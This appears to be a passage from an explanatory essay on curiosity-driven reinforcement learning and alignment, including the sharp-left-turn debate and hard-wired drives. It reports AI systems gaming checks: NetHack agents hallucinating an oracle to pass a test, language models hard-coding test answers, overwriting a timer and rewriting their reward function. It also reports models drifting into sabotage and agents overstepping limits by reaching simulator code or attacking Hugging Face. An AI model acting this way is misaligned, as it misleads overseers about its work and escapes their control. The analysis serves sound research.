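In the formulas above, the designer chooses a quantity such as surprise or coverage. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the designer describe the behaviour they want. The paper uses *NetHack*, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. About 10% to 20% of the game's screens show a short message, such as "The door opens."

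The researchers collected messages from games that other agents had played and showed them in pairs to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. For each pair, the model answered which message was the better sign, or that it had no preference. A small network then learned a score r for each message, so that the probability of preferring message a to message b is

P(a over b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

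If one message scores 2 points more than the other, the language model should prefer it about 88% of the time. The agent's intrinsic reward is the score of the current message, or zero if the score is below a threshold. The reward shrinks each time a message repeats within a game. The language model has no part in choosing actions.

An agent rewarded only for events that a language model preferred got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. It killed more monsters and survived longer, while the agent trained on the score hurried down into levels that were too dangerous for it. Klissarov and colleagues say this is partly because the language model prefers events, such as a door opening, that usually lead to something good, so the agent receives its reward earlier.

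To test how well a designer can direct the agent, researchers added one sentence to a prompt that contained no advice about the game. Each row of the table compares an agent with the added sentence to one without it.

| Added instruction | Measure | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer agents that maximise their gold | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Prefer agents that go down the dungeon | Levels descended | +17% | 9% to 26% |
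| Prefer agents that engage in combat | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

All three changes went in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. The table gives only the measure named in each instruction, so it doesn't show what else changed in the agent's play. The gold collector's reward also favoured messages about finding new rooms, which its instruction didn't mention.

A harder task gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both the task reward and Motif's reward succeeded in about 30% of games, and nobody had made progress on this task before without human demonstrations. But the agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared, then kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. They then stayed near another monster without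 attacking it until they hallucinated that it was the oracle, and the program counted the task as complete.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because Motif's reward on its own led to sensible play and agents with the task reward alone never found the trick. However, the flaw was in the task reward, whose test for success counted a hallucinated oracle. Agents with the task reward alone had the same incentive but lacked the skill to act on it, which agents gained from Motif's reward. Potential-based methods, which keep the best policy unchanged, would not prevent this, since they would preserve whatever the faulty test rewards. When the test didn't count hallucinated oracles, Motif still did well but succeeded less often.

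Klissarov and colleagues also reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same. With the new wording, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The rewording made no significant difference in the ordinary score task. It altered the language model's preferences, which changed the reward and, in the oracle task, the agent's whole strategy. A designer could not have predicted from reading the two prompts which one would lead to the trick.

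### Direction and content

Experiments like these support a distinction between what an agent seeks and what it learns. A drive can fairly reliably set the kind of thing the agent seeks, such as unfamiliar places, influence or gold, but the particular facts and skills it acquires depend heavily on what the environment offers.

Burda and colleagues' curious agents learned to play Atari games from a reward that contained nothing about any game. The skills therefore had to come from the games themselves, perhaps because their designers had put new things along the path to success. The same drive leads an agent astray when the novelty is in the wrong place. Forbes and colleagues mention a programmer who trained an agent to play *Pokémon* with an exploration bonus and ran into a version of the noisy-TV problem, because the game's animated bushes kept changing.

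Designers have more control over what an agent learns when they can specify what should vary. Lintunen's agents learned skills that differed in direction or in range, depending on the measure of similarity. When Lintunen combined the two measures, the agent learned 16 skills that differed in both ways. The space was empty and two-dimensional, so the agent could learn only how to move. Lintunen notes that in richer settings designers often have to choose how many skills the agent should learn and which features of the world to compare, based on what they already know about future tasks.

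Motif gives the designer another way to control content, by naming gold or monsters in an instruction. But this makes the drive more like an ordinary task reward. It depends on the meaning of particular events, so a drive based on gold is of little use in a game without it. Designers can use the same surprise bonus in different games because it doesn't refer to anything specific to one game.

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, argue that this dependence is a general weakness of intrinsic motivation. They expect an agent that seeks novelty or learning progress to learn the regularities of its own environment, and they expect that knowledge to transfer poorly. An agent that seeks influence in a forest, for example, might build a wooden fortress suited to the local terrain, which would not help it if it were moved to a desert. They propose rewarding an agent for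 how flexibly it can rework its own stored knowledge, such as a library of small programs for playing melodies that it can combine or generalise.

The position paper reports no experiments, so whether such an agent would adapt better is an open question. In the melody example, a new program becomes a candidate for the library only after it has proved useful for a melody the agent had to play. The designer's choice of melodies would therefore still decide much of what the library contains.

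## Whether an agent adopts its drive as a goal

Suppose a designer trains an agent in a maze with a bonus for entering new cells, then turns off learning and puts the agent in another maze where it can see the exit. This maze also has a door next to the exit, leading to a room the agent has never entered, and a switch on the wall that sets the agent's recorded bonus to its maximum without showing it anything new. If the agent leaves, the bonus has only helped it learn the task. If it enters the room, it has acquired unfamiliar places as a goal, meaning an outcome it steers towards even in situations unlike those in training. If it presses the switch, its goal is the reward signal. All three kinds of agent could have behaved alike in a training maze without the door or switch.

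Researchers disagree about which kind to expect. Much of the dispute concerns evolution, because it is the only process known to have produced generally intelligent learners with built-in drives.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection favoured animals that passed on more copies of their genes, directly or through relatives, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. But it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish for fitness, which no ape could have reasoned about. For most of history, following these drives led to offspring. When people became able to understand fitness, they did not adopt it as their aim, but went on enjoying good food and invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

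Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses this history to predict that some AI system will become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, far outside its training. He calls this change a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's good behaviour will not carry over along with its abilities. He argues that a learner picks up the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, because the same mistakes lead to failure in all of them. Nothing comparable draws its goals towards those of its designers, since it can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal. Soares therefore finds little reassurance in good behaviour before the change.

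He does not discuss curiosity bonuses, but his argument applies to an agent that has adopted its bonus as a goal. In the maze with the button that shows random pictures, pressing the button forever is worth 0.5 if β = 0.005 and the discount factor is 0.99. Leaving is worth 1, so the best policy is to leave. If the agent later learns to work a machine that earns three times as much bonus per step, staying is worth 1.5 and the best policy is to stay. Designers who had tested only the weaker agent would have seen nothing wrong, because the agent's ability has changed but its goal and the bonus weight have not.

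A novelty bonus rewards a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes reward functions that mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. In the paper's simple example, even a slight mixture leads to very poor results. Designers who add a novelty bonus mix the two on purpose, because work on the optimal reward problem shows that a limited learner can do better with such a bonus. The risk is that the agent outgrows the limits that made the bonus useful.

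### Whether evolution resembles training

Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, rejects the comparison between evolution and training, arguing that evolution is more like a search over training set-ups. Evolution adjusts the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process. Each animal then learns from scratch, and without culture everything it has learned dies with it.

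Pope uses the difference in speed between learning and evolution to explain why human abilities took off once culture began to preserve what people learned. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one. Even if culture passes on only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than it does through genes. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste of learning to eliminate, because they already put most of their computation into one large training run.

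He makes a similar point about values. Each person learns afresh, so ancient hunter-gatherers and people today are not one trained system in two environments. Someone today likes ice cream because eating it activates inborn reward circuits, not because a taste for wild honey has carried over to the wrong food. Human history therefore does not show that a system trained to behave well in one setting will behave badly in another. Designers can also reward the behaviour they want and step in when training goes wrong, which evolution cannot do.

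Pope concludes that we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress once we understand why human capabilities grew so quickly and see that the cause is missing from AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Soares grants that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did, but he doubts that current proposals will solve it.

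Pope's argument is strongest against the claim that an AI's ability will jump suddenly. It answers the worry about drives less well, because he also says that learners come to like whatever their reward circuits reward. He says designers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, but this is hard to do with a curiosity bonus because the designer does not choose which events earn it.

A curious agent is also more like an animal than most of the systems Pope discusses. He says that to repeat evolution's failure, developers would have to build a learner whose reward leaves out human aims, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that set it up, and let it run without supervision. An agent whose only reward is curiosity meets the first condition, and a long unattended run meets the third. The second is harder to judge, because the process that sets up such an agent is the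 designer's trial and error.

Pope considers AIs that seek out their own training data riskier than AIs that help with AI research, because a model's values come more from its data than from its architecture. A self-directed agent belongs to this riskier group, because it decides what experience to learn from next. Pope still thinks the risk is manageable, since training a model on a behaviour mainly makes similar behaviour more likely, but he is less sure about effects that build up over many rounds of training.

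Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, compares Soares's claim that ability carries over to new situations better than good behaviour does with the opposite claim. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI will learn on its own and how much under supervision. He is mostly pessimistic.

### What reward does to a learner

In 2022, Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, challenged a different premise, that training on a reward gives an agent that reward as its goal. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so training strengthens its habits of noticing and collecting rubbish. Training doesn't teach it to go for the button unless the network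 was already computing something about the button. In the maze, the bonus would strengthen a habit of going through unopened doors, but not a habit of looking for the switch.

Turner's argument is about agents that learn habits by trial and error. It doesn't cover agents designed to pursue reward by searching for the plan with the highest predicted reward, such as the one that hunted worms in the three corridors.

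In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) defends the core of his argument but withdraws one part. He had reasoned that an agent could not learn to seek reward early in training because it would know nothing about reward. But language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce text about earning it, which training can then strengthen. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to emerge by itself.

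Turner's other argument, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), is that genes cannot wire a reward to a learned concept such as "death" or "my family", because the location of the neurons that will represent it isn't fixed in advance. The functional areas of the brain develop very differently in people blind from birth, for example. Genes can connect a reward to signals whose location is fixed, such as those from the retina, and so could build a simple detector for cute faces. Turner infers that complex human values come from simple inborn rewards combined with learning. Designers have the same difficulty if they want to reward a concept that an agent hasn't yet learned.

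Commenters on the post suggested ways around the obstacle. One pointed to imprinting, in which a simple inborn circuit picks out a learned concept during a critical period. For example, a crude detector for large moving objects could fix a chick's attention on its mother. Another proposed that genes rely on older circuits that already track bodily states such as hunger. Turner put the chance that the genome reaches several such concepts at 3%.

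Curiosity avoids the obstacle because a formula for prediction error or disagreement doesn't have to locate any concept. It only compares a model's predictions, whatever they are about, with what happened or with one another. This makes curiosity much easier to hard-wire than a drive to do what people want, but it also means that nothing in the formula refers to people's wishes.

### What trained models pursue

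Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it had learned to pursue something that had only coincided with the reward during training. This fits Turner's account of how reward works and, on a tiny scale, Soares's prediction that abilities carry over to new situations better than the intended goal does.

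In his review of the evidence from language models, Turner notes that the leading models of 2025 often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing the answers that the tests expected into their code. He regards this as exploiting a badly specified task, not as pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model in gradual steps that might have led it to rewrite its own reward function, but it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

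Commenters on Turner's post questioned how clear the distinction is. One described a model that was told to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Like the switch in the maze, this changes the measurement itself. Another argued that OpenAI's o3 seemed set on "solving the task", meaning something closer to whatever earns reward than to what people intended. Such a model could cause the trouble people feared from reward-seeking models without valuing the reward signal itself.

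*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) complicates both positions. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, but also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users, which the researchers had not rewarded. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider bad behaviour did not appear. The same kind of reward led to different tendencies depending on how the prompt described the rewarded act, so a designer can't infer a model's goals from its reward function alone.

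The 2026 evidence is harder to interpret. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face sought better infrastructure without being prompted to, but the incident doesn't show which training rewards, if any, produced this behaviour.

These cases involve rewards for completing tasks, not for curiosity. The closest evidence on curiosity comes from Forbes and colleagues, whose agents took about 24 extra steps in DoorKey after training with a plain bonus. The bonus had a lasting effect on their behaviour, but the result does not show whether they would seek out new places in a different world. The test with the door and the switch would address this directly and would be easy to run in a grid world. A designer can also train one network to follow several bonus weights, as in NGU and Agent57, and then use only the policy whose weight is zero. But the policies share a network, so habits from the curious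 ones may carry over.

### Hard-wired drives as the designer's lever

If learned goals are hard to set directly, the designer can still choose the drives they develop from. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that might work like the brain, considers this the main way to shape those goals. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch. The rest, mostly the brainstem and hypothalamus, follows instructions in the genome and sends reward signals to the parts that learn. On this view, a squirrel and a person run similar learning algorithms but end up with different concerns, largely because their inborn rewards differ. A goal such as getting out of debt develops from inborn rewards and a lifetime of learning.

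Byrnes expects developers to include curiosity because a learner that starts from nothing needs some reason to gather information. Once an agent knows a lot, it can do without the drive. If it is trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, it will look for new information because it has learned that information helps. Byrnes therefore thinks designers could probably turn curiosity off at some point. He also doubts curiosity is enough at the start, since a curious agent might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people. The human brainstem directs attention to faces, and he suspects an artificial learner may need something similar.

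The designer will also want the agent to do a particular job. Byrnes imagines a developer who adds a reward for a rising bank balance to a curiosity bonus. These two inborn drives can work against each other. The agent might run an expensive experiment because it can't predict the result, or stop investigating a product's faults because the product is selling well. The bonus weight sets the balance between the drives, and neither gives the agent any concern for people. Byrnes expects developers to leave out human social instincts unless researchers work out how those instincts work and then persuade developers to include them.

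A fixed reward doesn't guarantee fixed goals. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes explains that many agents choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, not the reward function itself. The two can conflict. Someone who knows that a drug is addictive may refuse it, although taking it would be rewarding, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks their effect. Both people act on the learned estimate, and the second also changes what their reward system will respond to. An AI could do the equivalent by editing its reward function.

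Designers face risks whether they continue correcting an agent's learned desires or stop. If they continue, the desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. If they stop, the agent keeps the desires it has so far, which may apply badly to new situations. When a designer switches curiosity off by setting the bonus weight to zero, the agent's habit of seeking novelty should weaken if training continues, because novelty no longer earns reward. The habit remains if learning stops at the same time as the bonus.

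Byrnes also separates rewards that depend only on outward behaviour from rewards that depend on what is happening inside the agent. A penalty for lying belongs to the first group. In practice it penalises getting caught, so an agent trained on it may learn to lie carefully. Curiosity is one of the few existing rewards in the second group, because it depends on the agent's own predictions. He thinks human drives such as sympathy and pride also work this way. For example, someone can feel proud when alone, just by imagining a friend's approval.

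*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents these drives as a possible starting point for making AI safe. It argues that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably are too, but it leaves open whether people are. The proposal depends on an account of the brain that *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), by the same author, describes as a set of hypotheses in need of much more data. A reward is also not safe just because it depends on the agent's internal state. A surprise bonus depends on that state, and an agent can exploit it by watching static.

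In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) outlines a future AI system in which hard-wired drives are central. One module, the intrinsic cost, computes how undesirable the system's current state is. Designers write this module, which would contain basic drives such as curiosity, and training never changes it. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future costs. The system uses its world model to predict the results of possible actions and picks those with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun argues that such a system would be controllable, but Byrnes replies that this is true only if someone solves the hard problem of what the intrinsic cost module should contain.

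Fixing the module prevents one kind of failure, because further training can't erode the drive. But the critic still learns, so its estimates can go wrong in unfamiliar situations, as a person's can. The fixed module also has to judge situations through representations that the rest of the system has learned, which brings back Turner's problem of locating concepts. Prediction error is easier to locate than kindness. Fixing the formula doesn't determine what the agent pursues, because the same formula leads to red boxes in one world and blue ones in another.

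### Experiments that cannot be undone

Curiosity gives an agent a reason to try actions whose results it can't predict and may not be able to reverse. Atari agents run little risk, because a lost game starts again. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning likewise assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They prove that if an agent is guaranteed to eventually do as well as the best possible policy in any computable environment, then, under an assumption about the actual environment, it will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

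A simplified case shows why. Suppose the maze contains a chute that leads either to treasure or to a pit with no way out, and the agent can't tell which. From step 2 onwards, it tries the chute with probability 1/t at step t. The chance that it hasn't tried the chute by step T is

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T

which falls towards zero. The agent is therefore certain to find the treasure eventually if there is one, and equally certain to fall into the pit if there is a pit. If it tries the chute with probability 1/t² instead, the chance that it never does so stays at one half or more, however long it lives. It then has an even chance of avoiding the pit, but it also has an even chance of missing the treasure and so loses the guarantee.

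Practical agents have no such guarantee, and most of their bonuses fade, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will destroy themselves. But they have the same difficulty whenever they can't tell a dangerous action from a useful one. A novelty bonus is highest for the chute because the agent has never entered it, and several world models disagree most about what it contains. Noise filters don't help, because the pit is perfectly learnable.

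Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, such as a person, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. This makes exploration safer, but Mentee lacks the stronger guarantee, and its performance is certain only to approach the mentor's. In a small test world with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both the agents with the stronger guarantee and its weak mentor.

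Designers can also let an agent explore in simulation, where every mistake is reversible. But an agent trained only in simulation has had little reason to learn caution about actions it can't take back.

### Control against creativity

Designers build curious agents partly to discover things nobody thought to ask for. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether people can predictably control a system that is useful because it is creative. Tighter limits on what such a system may produce would prevent some welcome surprises as well as unwelcome ones.

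Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that the difficulty grows over time because these systems keep building on their own earlier output. A designer who checks the system today can't be sure the result will hold after many more rounds. Both papers set out problems and research questions, so they don't show how severe the conflict is in practice.

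In one small example, the same freedom to investigate led some agents on Cloos and colleagues' island to the mid-jump throw, which the researchers hadn't known about, and led others, in early runs, to the simulator's source code. The researchers sealed off the island in response, and the agents inside still found the throw. Limits on where an agent can act may therefore reduce its creativity less than limits on what it may try.

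That solution is less useful for an agent that does scientific research, because it has to act on the world it is studying. Someone could instead approve each experiment or practice task in advance, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for OMNI's choice of tasks. But skills combine, as when OMNI-EPIC's robots mastered two kinds of bridge and then a third that joined them. Someone approving tasks one at a time could approve every step toward an ability that nobody would have approved at the start.
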